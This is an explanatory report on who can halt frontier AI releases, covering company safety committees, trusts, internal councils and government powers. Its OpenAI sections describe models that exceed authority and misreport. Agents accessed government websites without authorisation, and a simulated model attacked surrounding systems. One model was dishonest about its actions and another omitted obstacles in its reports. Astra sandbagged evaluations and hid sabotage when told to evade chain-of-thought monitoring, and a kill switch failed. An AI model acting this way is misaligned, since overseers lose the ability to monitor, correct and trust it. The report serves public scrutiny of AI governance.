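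OpenAI released Astra two days later. The best evidence of who made the decision is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), according to which an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This is the procedure in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its statements of 18 August and 1 September or in its launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The committee may have received a briefing or even approved the launch, but OpenAI did not cite its approval when explaining the launch to the public.

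The committee would have had reason to discuss Astra, because OpenAI disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff and automated systems look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When testers told Astra to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage.

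Other results favoured a launch. When testers tried to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. In the simulation, a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A careful committee could have accepted the launch on this evidence or asked for more work on monitoring first.

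The delay to Astra shows that OpenAI's management was willing to give something up for safety. Management announced the restrictions, chose the new requirements and decided when Astra had met them, so the delay isn't an example of the committee overruling anyone.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models in late September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set this condition itself and would also judge whether it had met it.

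The following week, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that InfoCom relayed. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

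Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, CBS News reported, but OpenAI decided it had not met the required safety standard.

Jain is part of OpenAI's management. According to Yeniçağ, she became interim head of safety in July, when the company merged its safety and research work under Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. Jain's explanation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's internal safety process could stop a planned model release. None of the reports on the decision mentions a request or an order from the committee.

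Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and would sit on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and wrote that developers should slow down "as necessary". His announcement came six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra and 19 days before OpenAI held back its successor. This timing is the only evidence that he influenced the change, and OpenAI's own tests gave it sufficient reason to hold the model back.

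Beaumont called the decision a delay, while InfoCom reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release to concentrate on the safety of future models. Later events fit InfoCom's account better. OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The model was OpenAI's first external release to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help develop better AI.

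GPT-6.2 Astra had a fault similar to one in GPT-6.1 Astra. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI may have judged the fault milder this time, or thought its stronger safeguards made up for it. Outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or management lowered the standard. A recorded decision by the committee would be most useful in such a case, because management both set the standard and judged whether the model had met it.

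The table lists the main launches and holds. "None reported" means the public accounts discussed here do not describe any involvement by the committee, though it may have received a private briefing.

| Date | Launch or hold | Who reviewed, decided or explained it | The committee's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Launch of o1-preview | OpenAI, with reviews by the committee and the board | Reviewed the safety assessment, before it had authority to delay |
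| July–August 2025 | Delay, then launch, of the open-weight models | Altman announced the delay and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests | None reported |
| August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | OpenAI, citing the Safety Advisory Group | None reported |
| February 2026 | Launch of GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | None reported |
| July–August 2026 | Two-week training pause, and a longer hold on the largest run | OpenAI | None reported |
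| August 2026 | Internal restrictions on Astra and delay of its release | OpenAI | None reported |
| September 2026 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | The Safety Advisory Group recommended and OpenAI's leadership decided | None reported |
| September 2026 | Second training pause | OpenAI | None reported |
| September 2026 | Hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, through Jain | None reported |
| November 2026 | Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | None reported |

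OpenAI also releases many smaller products. In late September it added appendices to Astra's system card for two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra in October and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber in November. An always-on agent may not count as one of the "major model releases" on which OpenAI briefs the committee, because it runs on an existing model. But it lets a model with critical cyber abilities work for long periods with little supervision.

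### Allegations that OpenAI broke its own rules

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required at the High cybersecurity threshold. These safeguards protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its users. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act by itself over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

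This dispute was about missing safeguards, not the committee's approval. The committee could still have made the argument unnecessary by requiring protections, because its power to do so under the California memorandum did not depend on which reading of the framework was right.

A different problem with Astra was that some of its training continued in August, despite the framework's rule on halting the development of Critical models. OpenAI has a reasonable defence. By then it had set new security requirements and paused the work that didn't meet them, and it did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September. Not For Private Gain complained that the framework was outdated. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that it needed an approach going beyond the existing framework, but it released Astra before publishing a new one.

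The complaint about Astra comes closest to a claim that OpenAI lacked the committee's approval. If OpenAI judged Astra by new criteria, its 2024 promises presumably required the committee to approve them before the launch. Nobody has publicly alleged that the committee failed to approve them, but OpenAI has not said that it did.

Another dispute concerned the staff who assess such models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. If the Financial Times was right, the committee may have lost some of the people who produced the evidence it needed. However, the dispute doesn't involve a model being released without sign-off.

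Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote to the committee and two advisory bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* defended their conduct and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. It urged OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors and not to pursue developments that would make its models harder to monitor. The researchers did not allege that any launch had bypassed the committee.

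That omission is some evidence that no review was bypassed, because Korbak and Wang might well have heard if one had been. Korbak had investigated why models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. However, the letter was mainly about their dismissals, and they may not have known what the committee decided. The following month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi. The committee had received a specific warning about this problem, but it isn't publicly known whether the committee asked for any change before the launch.

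David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, made a broader criticism after he left. In an essay in The Atlantic, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that the company fixed problems only after they emerged. He cited the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. His criticism may be right even if the committee approved every launch, since a committee can approve a release under a poor safety process.

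### Whether any release lacked the committee's sign-off

There is no documented case of OpenAI releasing a model without a required sign-off from the Safety and Security Committee, or after the committee had ordered a halt. The allegations about OpenAI's compliance with the framework concern other matters. By contrast, people from inside OpenAI claimed that Microsoft had skipped a required review by the Deployment Safety Board.

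The record doesn't show that the committee approved every launch. OpenAI may not have needed the committee's approval, unless the "effective approval right" in the California memorandum covers individual launches. A release made while a written order to halt was in force would be clearer evidence of a breach.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such order was given, because few people would know about one and the committee treats its proceedings as confidential. In 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever used its powers. The first public allegation about Microsoft's Indian trial came about a year and a half after it took place. A dispute over a launch in September 2026 could easily still be secret two months later.

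Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether the committee asked it to. After each launch, OpenAI could publish the date of the committee's review, any request for delay and management's response. This would make the committee's work easier to check and need not reveal how to misuse a model.

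## What makes such a body independent of the developer

A committee with full legal authority to halt a launch may still hesitate to use it against the people who chose its members, so independence is separate from authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power over releases of any body that an AI company has publicly described, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of Anthropic but has no direct power over its releases.

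### The parts of independence

The power to remove members probably matters most. Someone who can end a member's term can punish an objection without overruling it, which can discourage the remaining members from objecting. The power to appoint matters less if members are then hard to remove. For example, a judge with a lifetime appointment can rule against the president who appointed them. But a company that picks every member can avoid the need to remove anyone by choosing people who seldom object.

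Money can also influence a member's judgement. A member with shares in the developer may lose money when a launch is delayed. A member whose business buys from the developer may want the new model early, while one whose business competes with the developer might gain from a delay. A fee for attending meetings is a smaller problem unless the member depends on the income.

Sharing members with the company's board makes such a body less independent but better informed. Directors who have approved a budget that assumes a June launch are badly placed to judge in May whether that launch is safe, though they hear about problems sooner than outsiders do. A body with no board members needs its own access to information, including the right to read test results and question employees without a manager in the room. Otherwise its members have to rely on chance, like the OpenAI director who learned of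 Microsoft's trial in India from an employee's passing remark.

Most members of such bodies have other jobs, so they need someone to read the raw results for them. If everyone who can explain the results works for the developer's management, members will mostly hear answers to questions that management thought to ask. Even two or three analysts would help, provided the body hires them itself and management can't reassign them.

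Finally, independence depends partly on whether members are free to speak in public. Even an advisory body has some influence if its members can announce that management ignored a warning, because the company has to consider how the announcement would affect its reputation. Some confidentiality may be justified, since employees will tell a body less if it publishes everything they say.

### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

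Since September 2024 the committee's members have been Zico Kolter, its chair; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026. Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but may only observe meetings of OpenAI Group's board. Christiano, too, is a non-voting observer on the company's board, appointed by the Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members sat on OpenAI's board. If they still do, three of the committee's five members help direct the company whose launches it may halt.

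Christiano's arrival raised the share of outsiders from one in four to two in five. It may also have fulfilled OpenAI's promise that, within a year of the reorganisation, a second Foundation director would have no seat on the company's board.

OpenAI describes all the Foundation's directors as independent except Altman, the company's chief executive. "Independent" here means roughly that a director isn't part of management. Such a director can still have a stake in management's plans, since most of them also sit on the company's board. Altman also has a vote on the Foundation's board, which presumably chooses the committee's members, though he can't remove a member alone.

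Kolter may be the hardest member to remove because, according to Fortune, he and state Attorney General Rob Bonta are the only people named in California's long memorandum with OpenAI. The memorandum does not guarantee him the job, but California would notice if he lost it.

Some of the members' outside interests support their independence from OpenAI, while others complicate it. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, 2024), so his career does not depend on OpenAI. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and protects AI systems and whose natural customers are AI developers. D'Angelo's company has sold access to chatbots from OpenAI and several rivals through its Poe service. Neither business interest shows that a member has judged a launch unfairly, and it is hard to predict whether either would make a member more or less likely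 to approve one. A public record of recusals would address most of the concern.

Christiano has a different kind of declared conflict, because he is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal keeps his role at OpenAI from influencing the government's work, but it also prevents an expert evaluator from working on the center's evaluations.

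He also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Few people understand the dangers of frontier models well enough to challenge a laboratory's staff, and most of them have worked for or advised a laboratory. A committee of people with no ties to the industry would be more independent but easier to mislead.

### What the committee can find out and say

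Kolter hears what management tells the company's directors, but the committee depends largely on employees for anything else. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, argued in a letter to the committee that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and that their freedom to raise concerns is itself a safety mechanism. They wrote that until the previous week, employees could disagree openly and draw on independent safety organisations.

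The researchers had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that they did not accept. Even so, their dismissal could make other employees more cautious, whoever was right. The committee could reduce the damage by giving staff a way to reach its members without going through management, and by telling them plainly which contacts with outsiders OpenAI allows.

It is unclear whether any employees work only for the committee. If managers refused to give it staff, it would have to appeal to the nonprofit's board, which includes many of the company's directors.

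Members seem freer to discuss AI risk in general than the committee's decisions. On the day he announced his appointment, Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's own safety practices. Kolter has kept the committee's decisions confidential. If management defied the committee, a member's most effective protest might be to resign and explain why.

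The committee's position may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement because it was struggling to sell its shares to the public at a good price. That is speculation, but the agreement contains the rules that keep Kolter off the company's board, and OpenAI will have strong commercial reasons to revisit it.

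### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation like OpenAI Group, created Class T shares in 2023 for its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors. The trustees can also remove the directors they elect. Class T shares carry no right to profits, and the trustees own no other stake in Anthropic.

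According to Anthropic, the trust's existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company influence over the choice but apparently no veto. The trust is more independent than OpenAI's committee on appointment and money, because trustees do not need the goodwill of Anthropic's management to stay and gain nothing from a successful launch.

Anthropic's trust has much weaker power over a release, however. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had appointed most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the documents for Anthropic's 2026 share sale. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus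 limits the trust to appointing directors and giving advice, and leaves strategy to the board.

Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think it unsafe. They can tell management, but management can disregard them. They can ask the directors to intervene, but the directors must use their own judgement and weigh shareholders' interests as well as the public's. They can also replace the directors they elect, but that would probably take longer than four days.

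The trustees have had some right to learn of such decisions in advance. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision with the board and the trust. The board also had to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy. These rules gave the trustees only advance notice and a chance to object. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these rights may not survive in the same form.

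### How the trust has used its power

The trust's known decisions are appointments. In May 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported that Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, praised Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority of the board.

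Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked on an online forum whether the trust elects a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised, and answered "Kinda". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share sale's registration document by the commentator thezvi, also treats one of the majority's seats as more complicated. If the majority depends on a single seat, the status of that seat could decide whether the trust's directors can outvote the rest. Its status would matter only if those directors voted as a bloc, which nothing obliges them to do.

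The trustees' backgrounds also matter for decisions about models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*, there were four in July 2026: Shah, who works in global health, foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine, legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic planned to add a fifth. None of the four became known for AI safety research, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

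That criticism is fair if the trust is supposed to judge models, but its main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker like Bernanke may be well qualified to do that. Anthropic (2026) presented his appointment largely as help with AI's effects on workers and economies. The more serious problem is that the trustees need someone who can tell them when a director is getting a technical question wrong.

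Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It resembles OpenAI's committee in form, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, names its members without describing any power to delay a model's release.

According to the same report, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules because the trust elects most of its board, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

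### Who can overrule the trust

Stockholders may be able to change or abolish the trust. Before the share sale, AI Lab Watch complained that they apparently could, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. It also argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

Anthropic moved much of the voting power to its founders before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the seven co-founders together control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. These include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the seven normally decides how to vote, so Dario Amodei doesn't control the share alone. Employees hold another class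 of shares that votes on certain special matters. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

This arrangement protects Anthropic's mission better against pressure from investors than against the founders' own mistakes. If outside investors demand a faster launch, they can't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. But if the founders misjudge a model, they can seek their employees' support to overrule the body meant to restrain them. The employees would have to agree, and they might not. At OpenAI, according to the dismissed researchers, 394 employees signed a petition in favour of pacing frontier development.

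Anthropic will eventually buy back the founders' share for nothing. This happens 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row. The trust can keep its own rights after the buyback. No founders would then have a controlling vote, but the trust's independence would still depend partly on the rules for amending its powers.

One argument for letting somebody overrule the trust is that its trustees choose one another and answer to no electorate, so a bad group could control the board for years. A paper that Fortune discusses prefers Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, and Fortune treats the investors' power to end the trust as the key difference between them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability and did not want to "fall apart". She still thought that a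 crisis like Altman's dismissal could happen at Anthropic. An override makes a bad trust easier to correct, but a developer that wants the trust to restrain its founders should not give them a large share of the votes needed to use the override.

### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own people. It now has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, which focuses on the dangers of very capable future systems. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly secured a promise of an ethics board, but Google never disclosed its members.

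Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model reaches a critical capability level, the laboratory draws up a plan for dealing with the risk, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve it. The framework lists these two councils and a compliance council at Google as examples, but doesn't state which of them must approve a given plan. Google has since revised the framework, so the procedure may have changed.

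Approval from Google's councils is formally more than advice, but the councils belong to the company, and senior executives can presumably replace their members or take a disputed case to someone higher up. The councils fail most of the tests of independence, though they probably have better access to information than any outside body. They can be useful for finding faults in a model, but they offer poor protection if Google's leadership decides to launch it anyway.

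### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI began in November by admitting embedded assessors. According to thezvi, Anthropic's promise is still a plan in its October filing. He adds that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone and regards the other measures as work for the whole industry.

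These evaluators keep their outside employers, which makes them more independent than a company's own safety staff. But OpenAI still decides whom to admit and what they may see. Their role also appears to be advisory, so management could release a model even if an evaluator found a serious fault just before launch.

The value of outside evaluators depends mainly on what they may publish. Reporting a disagreement without the company's permission gives outsiders a way to check its claims, whereas an evaluator who needs permission is closer to a consultant. Access also depends on employees being willing to talk. Even an evaluator with a desk in the company's office may learn little if employees worry that a conversation could cost them their jobs. The dismissed researchers warned that people close to the risks might no longer be able to work with third parties in an atmosphere of trust. One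 of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

At the end of that September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so the companies can choose whether to follow it.

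An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its own procedures, often months after the event. An audit could reveal that a launch skipped a required review, but it would not delay the launch. An auditor whom the chief executive can replace also has more reason to be lenient than one who reports to outside directors. OpenAI and Anthropic each already have a board committee of this kind, so the accord would add something at those companies only if it gave their committees new powers or made them publish their decisions.

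### Axon's ethics board

The case of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, shows what happens when a company openly overrides its outside experts. In 2018, Axon set up an ethics board with members from policing, civil rights and universities. The board could only advise, but Axon listened to it at first. In 2019, the company accepted the board's recommendation against putting face recognition on body cameras.

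In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. This plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected.

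Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned within days and published their reasons. Axon paused the project at about the same time. The resignations came amid wide public criticism, so the pause can't be attributed to them alone, but they prevented Axon from suggesting that the board supported the plan.

Smith had broken no approval rule, because the board's vote was only advisory. The members had influence because they were independent. They had careers elsewhere and were free to speak, so resigning harmed Axon much more than it harmed them. But a board can resign only once, and Axon then created a new advisory council. A company that expects protest resignations can also choose more loyal members or forbid them to speak publicly.

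Public resignation also depends on members knowing about the plan. Axon announced its drones publicly, but an AI company could release a risky feature without its advisers knowing.

The table compares the main bodies. "None known" refers to decisions about a particular release.

| Body | Kind of power over a release | Independence | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Approval, in OpenAI's description; any override is unknown | Joint body of two companies with a commercial interest; members unknown | Reviewed GPT-4 |
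| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require a halt | Partial: two of five members have no seat on the company's board | Formally requested delays, according to Kolter; models and results unknown |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None directly; elects and removes most directors, and advises | High on pay and appointment, though founders and employees can apparently overrule it | Appointed directors, including Hastings and Narasimhan |
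| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve plans for dangerous models, within the company | Low: internal bodies | None known |
| Embedded evaluators | Advice only | Outside employers, but the developer controls access | OpenAI admitted the first group in November 2026; none known to have affected a release |
| Auditor and board committee under the White House accord | No power to stop a release established | Depends on who hires the auditor and chooses the committee | None known |
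| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Advice only | High: outside careers and freedom to speak | Opposed the drone trial; nine members resigned after Axon announced a broader plan |

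## Public authorities that can stop a release by law

A government can stop a release without the developer's consent. Axon's ethics board could not, so its members could only resign when the company ignored them, and OpenAI's safety committee has its powers only because OpenAI agreed to them. In China, a developer may not launch a public chatbot until an authority gives permission, so the authority can block a launch by not responding. The European Union relies on powers to restrict or withdraw a model after launch, and the release is lawful until an authority acts. Britain and the United States mostly test models by agreement with developers, and the testing bodies cannot refuse a release, whatever they find. In June 2026, however, the US government used export law to force a model off the market three days after its launch.

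### Permission before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that only develops a model or uses it internally. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes almost any public chatbot.

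"Filing" sounds like handing in a form, but for the main models it works as an application:

1. The company tests its own service against a technical standard from February 2024, which lists 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination. It draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.
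2. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office. It submits the assessment along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tests the service itself and may demand changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the case. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

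The company must also file details of its algorithm under separate rules from 2022. A business that builds an app on a model already on the list needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered ones.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator to respond, so a slow regulator can delay a model as effectively as one that opposes its release. The standard mostly covers what a chatbot tells its users, especially political content, so a filing number is weak evidence that a model could not help someone carry out a cyberattack.

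Some companies have launched without permission. In 2024 the CAC's offices in Chongqing reported action against small firms that had put chatbots online without the assessment, including one that resold access to ChatGPT. In 2025 a national campaign against the misuse of AI targeted services that had skipped the filing. That June the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, but the total included products with other violations, such as apps that produce fake nude images. Regulators can order an unauthorised service to suspend, but by then people have used it.

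On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. After start-ups protested, the ministry replaced it on 15 March with a version that dropped the permission requirement and relied on warning labels.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get approval before launching a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can launch without waiting for a reply. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report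 serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by requesting documents. If these do not show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

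Article 93 then lets the Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that the developer comply with its duties. If the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, it can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making any of these requests, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

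The Act requires serious and substantiated concern only for risk-reduction measures, and gives no separate ground for restricting or recalling a model. The Commission could argue that a developer's refusal to hand over its safety tests is reason enough to restrict a model. The developer would probably answer that a recall is more drastic than risk reduction and should require at least as much evidence. The developer's argument seems stronger because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but only a court can settle the question.

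A developer that ignores the Commission's request for measures risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access for an evaluation or supplying false information. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, which may be less than it would lose if it were shut out of the European market for a year. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine.

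The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model under these powers, which it had held for four months by early December 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The procedure suits a dispute that can last months, but it would be slow against a model that someone is using for an attack, unless the developer cooperates.

### Delays under data protection law

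European regulators had already stopped or delayed AI services under privacy law, which lets an authority limit the handling of personal data. These cases had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. On 11 April the Garante set out the changes OpenAI had to make, including a clearer privacy notice and a way to object to the use of one's data, and it judged whether OpenAI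 had made them. The order led to a delay of about four weeks, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has a larger role, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. In June 2023 Google told the commission that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. The commission replied that it had not received a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to people's data, and Google postponed the launch. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, with more information for users and more control over their data. The commission had issued no order, and the GDPR didn't require Google to get its permission. Google presumably expected a formal investigation if it launched over the commission's objection.

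A year later the commission asked Meta to postpone training its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the training on 14 June 2024 and said that, without the European data, it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being. The assistant reached the EU only in March 2025, in a limited version that Meta had not trained on EU users' data. The commission again issued no order, and Meta chose to hold back the product after a request that covered only training.

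Google and Meta had good reason to take the commission's requests seriously, because it could also go to court. In August 2024 it used a provision of the Irish Data Protection Act for urgent cases to ask Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts. X agreed in court to suspend the practice.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government caused Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, which the company had launched in June 2026 as the public version of its most advanced system. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a second model, Mythos 5, was the same system with some safeguards lifted for a limited group of customers. Fable passed certain questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model.

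At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Telling American and foreign users apart at that scale was difficult, as S&P Global (2026) explains, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, which was the only practical way to comply.

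The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

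According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), CNN learned that Amazon had reported the jailbreak. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models but also develops its own. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm to a House committee that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

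Officials may have asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before issuing the order. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of another outlet's reporting, describes calls in which officials urged the company to remove Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly asked for more time and information and made no commitment. The summary is weak evidence because it relies on unnamed officials. If the account is accurate, the sequence resembles the Irish cases, but the order followed the request much sooner.

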